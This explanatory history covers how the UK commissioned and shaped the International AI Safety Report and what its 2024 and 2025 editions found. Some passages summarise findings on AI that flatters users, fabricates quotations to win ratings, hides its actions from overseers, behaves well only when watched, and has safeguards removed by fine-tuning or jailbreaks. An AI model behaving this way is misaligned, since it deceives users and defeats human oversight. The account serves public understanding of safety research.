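# The UK government's role in the International AI Safety Report

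## The commission at Bletchley Park and the rules for writing the Report, November 2023 to February 2024

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers and governments can reduce those risks. The UK government commissioned it at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and appointed the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as its Chair. British officials run its secretariat with staff at Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025.

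The Report is a scientific assessment for governments. The writers of such assessments review existing research rather than doing experiments, judge how strong it is, and tell policymakers where experts agree and disagree. The best-known examples are the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain that such assessments give countries with different interests the shared picture of the facts they need before they can act together, and that scientists keep their credibility by informing decisions without prescribing them. They consider AI harder to assess than climate change because its effects are more difficult to measure and predict. Much of the newest data also belongs to companies that guard it closely.

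### The summit and the commission

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society came to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint declaration in which they promised to build a common scientific understanding of the risks from "frontier" AI. The declaration, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that could perform a wide variety of tasks, plus certain narrow systems that could cause harm, where these match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. This definition sets no fixed threshold, so a model at the frontier in 2023 stops qualifying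 as better ones appear. The Report later took "general-purpose AI" as its subject and left out the narrow systems.

During the same week, the UK opened the AI Safety Institute, which took the name AI Security Institute in February 2025. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers wrote that its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute tests models and does research, but it is not a regulator. Ministers also wrote that it would house the Report's secretariat and that they expected its own research to inform the Report. They conceded that "frontier AI" was a contested term.

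Bengio was an obvious candidate on scientific grounds. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, and he sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. He was also already advising the British government. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023), dated 7 September, lists him first on its advisory board, which also included the director of GCHQ (the UK's signals intelligence agency) and the deputy national security adviser. The board moved to the institute in November, and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), from May, still lists him as a member. He was therefore advising the organisation that supplied his secretariat while he chaired the Report. That does not prove he deferred to it, but it is relevant to judging whether the Report was "independent".

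The mandate itself dates from the second day of the summit. It is a short text, the UK government's *Statement by the Chair on 2 November 2023* (2023), where "the Chair" means the UK as host of the summit and not Bengio. Its terms were as follows:

- The countries at Bletchley would support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, then known as the "State of the Science" report.
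- Bengio would chair it, with a group of leading AI academics to support him and an Expert Advisory Panel from the attending countries and other partners to advise.
- The writers would summarise the best existing research and identify priorities for more, without producing new material.
- The scope would be narrow: the latest research on the risks and capabilities of frontier models.
- The Report would contain no policy or regulatory recommendations, though it should help to inform policy.
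- It would come out before the next summit, and should complement work at the UN, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI.
- The UK would set up the secretariat.

The attending countries "agreed to support" the Report, whereas the UK "commissioned" its Chair, and this difference in wording matters to the question of who owned the Report. In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, Bengio likewise thanked the UK government for appointing him, and argued that international collaboration had to start from the "scientific lay of the land".

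### What the government wanted from it

Six days after the summit, Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the event, and Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, answered questions from MPs. The transcript is the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Clifford was mainly concerned about timing, because he expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times the investment that had gone into GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Nobody, including the people building them, could tell in advance what these models would be able to do. He argued that governments needed "something of a consensus" on the state of the technology and the science to make progress together.

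He also said that the UN had just announced a high-level body on AI, but that UN processes traditionally take a long time and the government did not want to depend on one for the next summit. Ministers liked the choice of Bengio partly because he saw the urgency and would commit to a date. Mian told the committee that the taskforce's advisory board "was how we got to know Yoshua Bengio".

On 2 November the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a session for "like-minded" countries on security and the testing of new models. The UK had decided early on not to hold that conversation with China. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a separate session for ministers from all the attending countries, and its main output was the agreement on the Report. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that China took part and signed up, which he counted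 among the gains. This is one side's account of a closed meeting, but China is on the list of countries attached to the mandate and later nominated a member of the panel, so there is little reason to doubt him on the main point. The UK and China could both support a review of published science at a time when joint security testing was not possible.

Aaron Bell, an MP, asked whether the text would be out of date at once if 28 people had to agree it. Clifford replied that this worry was why the UK had pushed for the next summit to follow in six months rather than twelve. He did not dispute that everyone would have to agree, but under the rules the government published three months later, only the Chair had to agree the text.

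### The principles and procedures

Those rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of principles and procedures dated 1 February 2024. The title was the project's new name, which replaced "frontier AI" with "advanced AI".

Under the rules, the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the Report from beginning to end. He has the final decision on its scope, writers and content, including the wording of the final version. He appoints the researchers in the writing group and the senior advisers who guide them. Governments choose their own representatives on the Expert Advisory Panel. The Chair presides over the panel, which meets at least twice for each report to comment on drafts.

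The secretariat's duties look administrative on paper, but several of them touch the text. It must:

- manage the recruitment of the writing group and advise the Chair on who should be in it;
- form the panel with the governments concerned, and convene it;
- collate the panel's comments and coordinate the edits that follow from them;
- meet the Chair regularly and advise him in all his duties; and
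- advise him on making the Report suitable for a policy audience.

When panel members disagree, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring them to consensus. If the panel's meetings end without consensus, the Chair decides the substance. The secretariat then circulates a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees may have the differing view printed in a footnote or an appendix, as Ireland's representative did in May 2024. A government can therefore put its objection on record but cannot delay publication or change a sentence that the Chair wants to keep.

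Clifford had described a different arrangement to MPs. He said a small secretariat would "physically type the report" and the panel would provide the scientific expertise. Under the February rules, a writing group chosen by the Chair provides the expertise and drafts the report, and the panel comments on its drafts. The change took the drafting away from both officials and the governments' nominees.

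The rules also require contributors to disclose their interests. The writers must make clear where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. Because the field moves quickly, the writers may cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed. The Report must stay neutral on policy. The government planned two publications, for the second and fourth quarters of 2024, but the second slipped to January 2025. It made both Crown copyright or Crown-owned copyright.

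The rules covered only those two publications, and the government was supposed to review and update them before any more were published. They appear on the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The page's change log up to July 2025 shows only one update after first publication, a new list of panel members.

Accounts differ on who wrote the rules. Pouget and colleagues state that the UK "unilaterally established the procedures" and gave the Chair full editorial control. In the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), officials describe the same procedures as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Hogarth (2024), writing as chair of the institute in the *third progress report* on 5 February, mentions that the panel had first met the week before. The government published the rules that same week. Both accounts can be true if British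 officials drafted the rules and the panel agreed to them at its first meeting, but the panel would have had very little time to change anything.

### How far the comparison with the IPCC holds

Ministers cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a source of best practice in the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the press release that announced the rules. Clifford had been more guarded about the comparison. He told MPs that the idea came from the IPCC but that there were "obviously ways in which it does not fit", and later in the session he said he hesitated to make the analogy at all.

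His caution was justified, because the most important difference between the two processes is what governments do to the text. IPCC member governments endorse reports at different levels (IPCC, 2024). They approve each Summary for Policymakers line by line, in session with the scientists, until the participating countries agree. They adopt the longer synthesis reports section by section. They only accept the full scientific chapters as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without reviewing each line. The authors take part throughout to keep changes to a summary consistent with the underlying science.

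The Report went through none of these steps. Its status is closest to that of the IPCC's underlying chapters, except that it has no acceptance step. This makes practical sense, because an IPCC cycle usually takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues, and Bengio had about six months. Government approval could also distort the content. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise.

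But line-by-line approval also has benefits. Governments that have argued over every sentence find it hard to disown the result afterwards, and officials from many countries come to know the subject and one another. The UK gave up these benefits for speed and the scientists' independence. The Report's findings bind no government, and the United States could later decline to back the 2026 edition without rejecting anything it had approved. Pouget and colleagues accept such compromises as inevitable in a new and urgent project. They recommend a slower process at the UN, with governments deeply involved, alongside a fast and independent one like Bengio's. One of their paper's two dozen authors, Kwan Yee Ng, belonged to the Report's writing group, so the paper is not entirely an outsider's view.

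### Who sat on the panel

Official figures for the number of participants run from 28 to 33. The lists behind them grew in small steps.

| Date | List | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 | EU | 29 |
| 2 November 2023 | Mandate for the Report | 29 (with Mexico) | EU | 30 |
| 1 February 2024 | Expert Advisory Panel | 30 (with New Zealand) | EU, UN | 32 |
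| January 2025 | Expert Advisory Panel | 30 | EU, UN, OECD | 33 |

The February rules add to the confusion by counting the EU as a nation among their "31 nominated representatives" of nations, alongside one representative from the UN. New Zealand had its seat well before it joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. The panel was not yet complete, although the press release referred to 32 prominent figures. *An International AI Panel* (Arnold, 2024), a blog post that reproduces the list from the press, shows Kenya and the Philippines as still "awaiting nomination". The OECD's representative appears in the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025).

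Clifford had told MPs that governments would nominate experts from outside government, "largely academics", without big commercial interests, so that all the countries could take part on an equal footing. A companion page to the rules with the same title, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), lists the members and was later updated. Going by their job titles, ten of the thirty national members worked in a ministry or as a science or technical adviser to their government. They include Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce, France's national coordinator for AI, and the UK's nominee, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser Dame Angela McLean. Another five came from state agencies, including the Israel Innovation Authority and Singapore's infocomm authority. Three held senior posts in companies, including Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer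 of Sony, whose membership is hard to reconcile with a request to avoid big commercial interests.

That leaves twelve from universities, research institutes and expert bodies, or perhaps fewer, since China's member, Yi Zeng, worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution. Clifford's expectation was wrong for at least half of the national seats. The UK could not have enforced it, because each government nominated its own member, but the UK did not set an example either. Pouget and colleagues point out that the membership was also skewed towards richer countries. The presence of officials matters less for the text than it would at the IPCC, because the panel can only advise.

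### Where the UK could influence the text

The UK had its greatest influence on the Report before the writing began. It chose the Chair and, indirectly through him, the writers. It limited the Report to reviewing the capabilities and risks of the most advanced AI, and it tied the deadline to a diplomatic calendar. A Chair with different views on the dangers of AI, or a mandate to weigh benefits equally against risks, could have produced quite a different document under the same procedures.

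Once drafting began, the UK's influence was less direct. British officials could suggest writers, and they sorted the panel's comments and coordinated the edits. Their advice on presentation could affect which findings a busy minister would notice. The dispute procedure does not require anyone to publish the comments or the secretariat's advice, so outsiders cannot measure how much either affected the Report. Like every other participating country, the UK also had a seat on the panel. By January 2025, Chris Johnson held that seat. He was chief scientific adviser at DSIT, the ministry that sponsored the Report.

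The institute's research could also have influenced the text, though less than ministers' hopes for it might suggest. According to Pouget and colleagues, the interim version relied on published sources and had no mechanism for including classified or proprietary data. The Report could use results from the institute's confidential tests of unreleased models only once those results were published, as with anyone else's work.

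The UK government also paid Mila for work on the Report. A contract notice of August 2024 puts one payment at £200,000 before VAT. Officials awarded it without competition, on the ground that only Mila could supply the service. For the following edition, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025) gives a value of £720,000 for another direct award to Mila, covering about ten months from June 2025. The stated reason for this contract was that the UK institute needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the people who would deliver the Report, including technical specialists to write content. The UK therefore paid for the specialists, but they were not on the civil service payroll. The contract values exclude the salaries of the British officials in the secretariat.

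The Chair nevertheless had the final say. In his foreword to the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that it was important to him that the UK had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists writing it. According to the front matter, the writers, led by the Chair, had full discretion over the content, and the text does not represent the views of any supporting government. Crown copyright does not weaken this independence much, since the UK released the text under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone reuse it. In its progress report of May 2024, however, the AI Security Institute listed the interim report as its own "Product 3".

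The government went further in 2025, when it said on its page for the first full edition that there had been "no industry or government influence over the content". That cannot be literally true, because serving officials from at least ten governments sat on a panel set up to comment on drafts, and Bengio credited the panel with shaping the interim report's scope. The rules support the narrower claim that governments, including the UK's, could argue for changes but could not insist on them.

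## The interim report of May 2024

The UK government published the interim report on 17 May 2024, a few days before ministers and AI companies met in Seoul for the second summit. Bengio and the writers had about six months to produce it, and they had written rules to work under for only the last three and a half months.

### The 75 contributors and the institute

The front matter credits 75 experts, a total that matches the list of names only if Bengio is left out. By that list, 32 sat on the Expert Advisory Panel and 26 were senior advisers, mostly professors. The other 17 wrote the text, which cites more than 850 sources. They were the scientific lead, Sören Mindermann of Mila, and the 16 members of the writing group, led by Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a think tank in Berlin.

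Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the panel, said in the UK government's press release for the launch, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, that he was glad to see his "major suggestions" in the text, but he did not say what they were.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) described its role as coordination. In its May progress report, it wrote that the UK had published the interim report by "coordinating 30 countries". Its web page for the interim report describes the document as chaired by Bengio and "coordinated by AISI". The institute did not claim in either place to have helped draft it.

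However, the secretariat also thanked five UK-based organisations, including the institute itself, for support, comments and feedback. The institute's staff could therefore have affected the text both by handling everyone's comments and by submitting their own. The acknowledgements do not record what they suggested.

### From frontier AI to general-purpose AI

The Bletchley mandate had asked for a review of frontier AI. The interim report made general-purpose AI its subject instead, and defined "frontier AI" only in the glossary, as the summit's term. It classed a model as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if developers can adapt it to do so. The tasks may all lie within one field, so AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, qualifies as well as chatbots.

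The change was smaller than it looks, because the interim report covers only general-purpose AI at least as capable as the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. This restores the moving threshold of the Bletchley definition. The main difference is that the report excludes narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a few similar ones. It explains that time was short, that general-purpose AI was advancing fastest, and that researchers understood its risks less well. It accepts that narrow AI can also do serious harm, for example through biased hiring decisions or car crashes. It does not apply the limit strictly, since its section on bias draws on studies of facial recognition and of tools that predict reoffending.

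In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio wrote that he was "confident that this was the right decision". He admitted that it is hard to define any group of AI systems precisely, and promised clearer boundaries in the next report. Pouget and colleagues objected that advanced general-purpose systems are only a small part of AI, and that recommendation algorithms and facial recognition already have large effects on societies. They described the gap fairly, but the UK's mandate had already excluded most such systems, and Bengio would have had to go well beyond it to cover them.

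The government was slow to switch from the term "frontier AI" to "general-purpose AI". On its web page for Bengio's interim report, it calls the document a step towards understanding "frontier AI risks", and two paragraphs later explains that the document covers only general-purpose AI.

### What the experts believed in May 2024

The experts disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Each year, developers had been training leading models with about four times as much computing power and two and a half times as much data as the year before. If this continued, by the end of 2026 some models would take 40 to 100 times more computing power to train than the largest published in 2023. Some experts expected such growth to bring rapid or even extremely rapid progress. Others thought this type of model lacked essentials such as causal reasoning. If so, progress would depend on research breakthroughs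 that nobody could predict.

They agreed more about what existing models could do. Most thought the models could write short programs and solve textbook problems in mathematics and science, but could not reliably avoid false statements or develop entirely new complex ideas. These judgements dated quickly, and by January 2025 Bengio and a larger team were reporting expert-level results in some tests of scientific reasoning and programming.

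The writers sorted the risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" effects on society. For a policymaker the strength of the evidence matters more, and it varied a great deal:

- **Harms already occurring.** These included scams, fake sexual images of real people and biased outputs. Research also linked the arrival of ChatGPT to lower employment and earnings among freelance writers, editors and proofreaders.
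- **Cyberattacks and biological weapons.** The writers found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. The few available studies did not clearly show that it made pathogens easier to obtain than an internet search did. The writers added that larger future threats were hard to rule out.
- **Jobs.** By one estimate, AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies. Many economists expected new jobs to make up for some or all of the losses.
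- **Loss of control.** Experts broadly agreed that current systems could not escape human control, and disagreed about future ones.

The interim report found that no safety method could provide "quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose AI models or systems". This meant nobody could put a reliable upper limit on how often a model would cause harm.

The difficulty arises because developers train these models on large amounts of data instead of programming them line by line. The resulting model can contain trillions of numerical components whose workings developers mostly cannot interpret, so they test it on samples of inputs, which the interim report called "spot checks". A model may behave differently with other users or after later changes, so good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in untested cases. Developers also train models to resist known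 attacks, but attackers could usually find new ones with low to moderate effort. This finding did not rest on any forecast, which arguably made it the most useful one for ministers who had just heard that the forecasts conflicted.

### How the writers handled disagreement: the example of loss of control

The February rules required the interim report to explain disagreements, and its section on loss of control is a good example of how it did this. The report used the term for possible futures in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain advanced AI agents (systems that plan and act with little oversight), even when these agents are clearly causing harm.

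According to the interim report, experts agreed that existing AI systems posed no significant risk of loss of control because their abilities were too limited. They disagreed about future systems. Some found loss of control implausible, some found it likely, and some thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The dispute was hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood.

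The report then described the evidence and its limits. Some of the evidence concerns systems that achieve their objectives in unintended ways. For example, chatbots shift their stated views towards the user's, regardless of the truth, because this gets them better feedback. More capable systems can find more such shortcuts, but some of the more capable recent models had been easier to control because of better tools for training and oversight.

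Other evidence comes from mathematical studies, in which many idealised agents would gather resources and avoid being switched off because both help them achieve their goals. The interim report pointed out that most of these studies assume a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have substantial influence over the goals of their systems.

Several hundred AI researchers had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The interim report noted that the statement did not explicitly mention loss of control, and that opinions cannot replace research.

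A reader can follow each side's reasoning and see what evidence might change it, but the interim report rarely indicates how many experts held each view. "Some experts" might be a handful or a majority, so a minister could not tell from the report how worried to be. Bengio partly conceded the problem in his closing note, writing that the next report should in some cases be more explicit about how compelling particular studies were.

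### Ireland's dissent and the dispute over tone

Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, the state research funder, was the only panel member whose differing views the interim report printed. Before publication, however, he had said in the Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety* that the report would be crucial to avoiding a late rush to regulate.

The appendix records two notes from him. In the first, he called the general tone "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the writers had described the future as open, but thought their language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In the second, he asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and the range of regulatory approaches.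 He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments carried out before developers build and release a system, and called their absence a significant omission.

The two notes conflict, because the second would have added more potential harms to a document that the first criticised as too gloomy. The text partly supports the first note's complaint about tone. It gives the benefits of AI in education, medicine and research a few sentences and the risks a long chapter, and both the executive summary and the conclusion close with a reminder that "the stakes are high". However, it also says more than once that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable.

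The interim report justified this balance on the grounds that people can enjoy the benefits of AI safely only if its risks are properly managed. That is a reason to report on the risks, but not to leave out the benefits, since a minister considering whether to restrict a system has to weigh both. A better explanation is that the UK had asked for a review of capabilities and risks. Even so, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote in her foreword of a shared understanding of "the opportunities and risks", which implied a broader document than the government had commissioned.

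Pouget and colleagues also listed the focus on risks as a limitation. They argued that many countries and companies care at least as much about the benefits, and that governments hoping to build up their own AI industries, such as China's and France's, may not act on a report about risks alone. But they also thought that widening the scope would slow the work and give countries more to disagree about. They disagreed with Seoighe about the tone, calling the interim report a "sober yet prudent overview".

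The January 2025 edition kept the focus on risks but explained it more fully. It described the benefits of AI as vast but outside its scope, and warned that uncertainty about the future can lead to fatalism. The explanation reads like a reply to Seoighe, although Bengio and the writers did not say what prompted it.

By then he was defending their approach. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he said that the task had been to ask what could go wrong. He added that "the team in the UK" had dealt with Ireland's human rights objection in later versions, which suggests that at least one panel member credited British officials with getting the text changed. He also said that Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, had joined the core writing group, but the published list has her as a senior adviser, so his memory of the process was not exact. His request on regulation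 had less success, because the January writers again declined to comment on which policies were appropriate.

### Consensus or disagreement?

Some press coverage focused on how little the experts agreed. Computer Weekly put this in its headline, *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, but the idea came from the government, whose press release had described a "lack of universal agreement among AI experts". The article opens with almost the same words. In Canada, Hemmadi (2024), in *Bengio’s landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, called the report "the world's highest-stakes literature review", though one with "well-worn" concerns, and said its message was that the field is moving very fast in an unclear direction.

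The experts disagreed about the forecasts but largely agreed about current harms, how poorly anyone understood the models, and the lack of safety guarantees. The emphasis on disagreement is therefore misleading on everything but the forecasts. Governments got the rough consensus that Matt Clifford had wanted on the present state of AI, but not on what the next models would be able to do.

### The Chair's note and the promises for the next edition

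In his closing note, Bengio explained how the short timetable had limited the report. He had deliberately excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, and had consulted only "a very limited set of civil society organisations". The panel included a few company executives, but the exclusion kept out the leading AI developers. The writers cited the companies' published research but had no direct advice from the people who knew the newest models best.

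Bengio invited companies and civil society to send evidence for the next edition to an address at DSIT, so the sponsoring ministry would receive it first. He also promised more coverage of the environment and the global "AI divide", by which he meant the obstacles that keep people around the world from sharing equally in AI's benefits.

The January 2025 edition shows how far he kept these promises. Its main text as a whole is about two and a half times as long as the interim report's. The page counts below are approximate.

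| Promise | Interim report, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry comment | Excluded | 14 companies listed as reviewers |
| Civil society comment | Four UK bodies thanked, besides the institute | 19 organisations listed as reviewers |
| The AI divide | 1 page | 4 pages |
| The environment | 1 page | 11 pages |

The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not OpenAI. The companies commented on the text but did not join the writing group. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), on Bengio's own website, listed environmental damage among the systemic risks. The longer treatment the following January added detail on water use and on emissions from making the hardware.

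He only partly kept the promise on the AI divide. The longer section, titled "Global AI R&D divide", is mainly about which countries have the researchers and computing power to develop AI. The report gave less attention to who benefits from AI, as one would expect given that it left most benefits out of its scope.

Okolo (2024), a member of the writing group, had also called for broader participation. *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* proposed that governments, researchers and civil society advocates from the Global South take part in the final version. Some of the new reviewers were from the Global South, including Lelapa AI, a South African company, but no new countries joined the panel for the January edition.

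## The first full edition of January 2025

The UK government published the first full edition on 29 January 2025, about a month after the end of the quarter set by its own rules, the last of 2024. The writers considered evidence that appeared before 5 December 2024, so they finished writing within that quarter. The delay did little harm because the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris, did not open until 10 February.

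Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had commissioned the Report, and Labour inherited it after winning the July 2024 election. Kyle, the new technology secretary, sent it to the chair of the Commons science committee with a letter that opened with Labour's plan to use AI for economic growth and turned to the Report only in the second paragraph (Kyle, 2025). But he kept the Conservatives' terms: the same Chair, a secretariat in the institute and no policy recommendations. He also shared the foreword with Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, which linked the Report to the French summit.

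### Who contributed

The report had 96 expert contributors. Bengio gives that number in his foreword, and it matches the list of contributors: the Chair, 33 panel members, the scientific lead, the lead writer, 28 members of the writing group and 32 senior advisers. Ministers and officials spoke of 100 experts, which seems to be a rounding.

The UK Government's press release, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, also makes a second, more important error. It states that 30 countries and three international organisations nominated all 100 experts. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) repeats this error, though it gives the number of experts as 96. Governments and organisations nominated only the panel. Bengio appointed the writers and senior advisers, so he chose the range of opinion among them.

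The contributors held a wide range of views on AI. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists warning that people could lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil* with Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group.

### What general-purpose AI could do

The International AI Safety Report concluded that general-purpose AI had improved quickly and that further progress might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Its clearest evidence came from GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that people without a doctorate in the subject cannot answer even with internet access. In June 2023 GPT-4 scored 33%, slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 49% in May 2024, and in September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 70%, about as well as experts with a doctorate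 in the relevant field.

The last jump was due in large part to a new method. The o1 model writes out a long "chain of thought", in which it splits a problem into steps and tries different approaches before it answers. This takes more computing power each time someone uses the model. Two studies found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of that computing power. Developers could therefore get better results without training a bigger model, but each equal gain required multiplying the computing power by roughly the same factor.

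The International AI Safety Report also said that the models could not do household work as robots, consistently avoid false statements, or independently carry out programming or research projects lasting several days. The limit on long projects has since weakened. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Some of the text was already out of date when it was published, because OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, after the writers had finished. Bengio added a note about the results at the front. On some tests of programming and scientific reasoning, o3 did better than many, though not all, human experts. It also made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought was out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the writers assessed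 the risks, and added that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how o3 performed on real work. He could hardly have added the note in time if 30 governments had needed to approve the text line by line.

### The three classes of risk

The writers kept the interim report's three classes and expanded each one. The page counts below are approximate and come from the contents list.

| Class | Chapters and their length in pages |
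|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals (5), manipulation of public opinion (5), cyberattacks (7), biological and chemical weapons (9) |
| Malfunctions | Unreliable output (4), bias (8), loss of control (10) |
| Systemic risks | Jobs (9), the global research divide (4), market concentration (5), the environment (11), privacy (5), copyright (5) |

The evidence on biological weapons had changed most. In May 2024, the few available studies did not clearly show that AI helped more than an internet search. By January, the International AI Safety Report could cite tests in which evaluators judged o1's plans for producing biological threats to be better than plans by experts with a doctorate 72% of the time. Accuracy on questions about how to release a biological weapon had risen from 15% with GPT-4o to 80% with o1. OpenAI raised its assessment of the biological risk from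 "low" to "medium".

These numbers should be read with caution, because a good plan does not give anyone the materials or laboratory skill to carry it out, and OpenAI had not tested whether o1 helped novices. The International AI Safety Report pointed out both limits and added that much of the relevant research is secret.

They were less certain about cyberattacks. Researchers had built AI systems that found and exploited some software vulnerabilities on their own and, with human help, discovered a previously unknown one in widely used software. It remained unclear whether this favoured attackers or defenders. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an article on the 2026 edition, describes a growing use of AI in real cyberattacks.

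The measured effects on jobs were still small compared with the forecasts. Four months after the release of ChatGPT, one online labour market had 2% fewer writing jobs, and its writers earned 5.2% less a month. Customer service agents became 14% more productive with AI. Some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others expected no such sudden change.

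### Loss of control

Experts disagreed about loss of control as widely as they had in May 2024, but the International AI Safety Report did more to explain why.

The International AI Safety Report distinguished two kinds of loss of control. In "passive" loss of control, people hand decisions to AI systems that are too fast or complex to oversee, or stop checking systems because they trust them. In "active" loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight, for example by hiding what they are doing. Most research concerns the active kind, which depends on whether future systems will be capable of undermining oversight and whether they would do so.

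The disagreement about capabilities is largely about how fast AI will progress. The International AI Safety Report could not rule out that AI would become capable enough within several years if progress was extremely rapid, but considered this unlikely if progress was slower. Ministers can therefore judge how worried to be by watching the pace of progress, which is more guidance than the interim report offered.

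Whether AI systems would use such capabilities depends on what they learn in training, and the writers described two ways in which this goes wrong:

- **Goal misspecification.** Developers reward the wrong behaviour. In one study, people short of time rated an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write increasingly false but convincing ones, with invented quotations.
- **Goal misgeneralisation.** The feedback is right but the system draws the wrong lesson. Researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game. Because the coin at first always lay in the same place, the system learned to go to that place, and it ignored the coin when it appeared elsewhere.

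An AI system that can tell when people are watching might learn to behave well only then. In January 2025 there was little evidence of how likely this was. A year later, according to Transformer, models were increasingly aware that researchers were studying them, which made safety tests before release harder.

The interim report had raised doubts about the mathematical studies of this risk. The full edition added a more basic one: many of the studies assume that an AI system has "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly.

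### Open-weight models

The discussion of open-weight models was largely new. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and when a company publishes them, anyone can download and adapt the model. Kapoor led this part of the text, according to *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025).

Publishing a model's weights helps researchers find flaws and lets smaller companies build on a model they could not afford to train, but it cannot be undone. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, fits on a USB stick, so Meta cannot recall every copy.

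The International AI Safety Report described broad agreement that governments should judge openness by "marginal risk", meaning how much a release adds to the danger from what people already have. Kapoor told Ali about a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a language model supplied information for making a biological weapon. All of it was also on Wikipedia, so the marginal risk was low. The marginal risk was higher for sexual images, because several studies found that abuse rose significantly after the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion.

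The writers acknowledged that regulators using this standard could approve a series of models that each add only a little risk to the one before, and still end up with one that is unacceptably dangerous. Regulators therefore need a fixed limit on risk as well as a comparison with the previous model.

### What could reduce the risks

The report again found no method that could guarantee safety. It described a strategy called "defence in depth", in which developers combine several imperfect protections so that one may work where another fails. The individual protections were weak. For example, researchers could undo GPT-3.5's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples, and users found ways round o1's safeguards within days of its release.

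The International AI Safety Report also concluded that safety evaluations were not thorough enough for the government frameworks and company commitments that relied on them. Outside researchers often lacked the access they needed, and companies under competitive pressure had reasons to spend less on safety.

### The evidence dilemma

The first full edition is best known for a dilemma that these findings raise, whether to prepare for a risk before there is clear evidence of it. The International AI Safety Report argued that AI can advance in sudden leaps, so risks can appear quickly. Student cheating with AI, for example, went from negligible to widespread within a year. The faster a risk appears, the less time there is to respond and the more valuable preparation becomes. But preparation has to begin while the evidence is incomplete, and the risk may never materialise.

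Governments then face what the International AI Safety Report called an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared or make the risk impossible to reduce.

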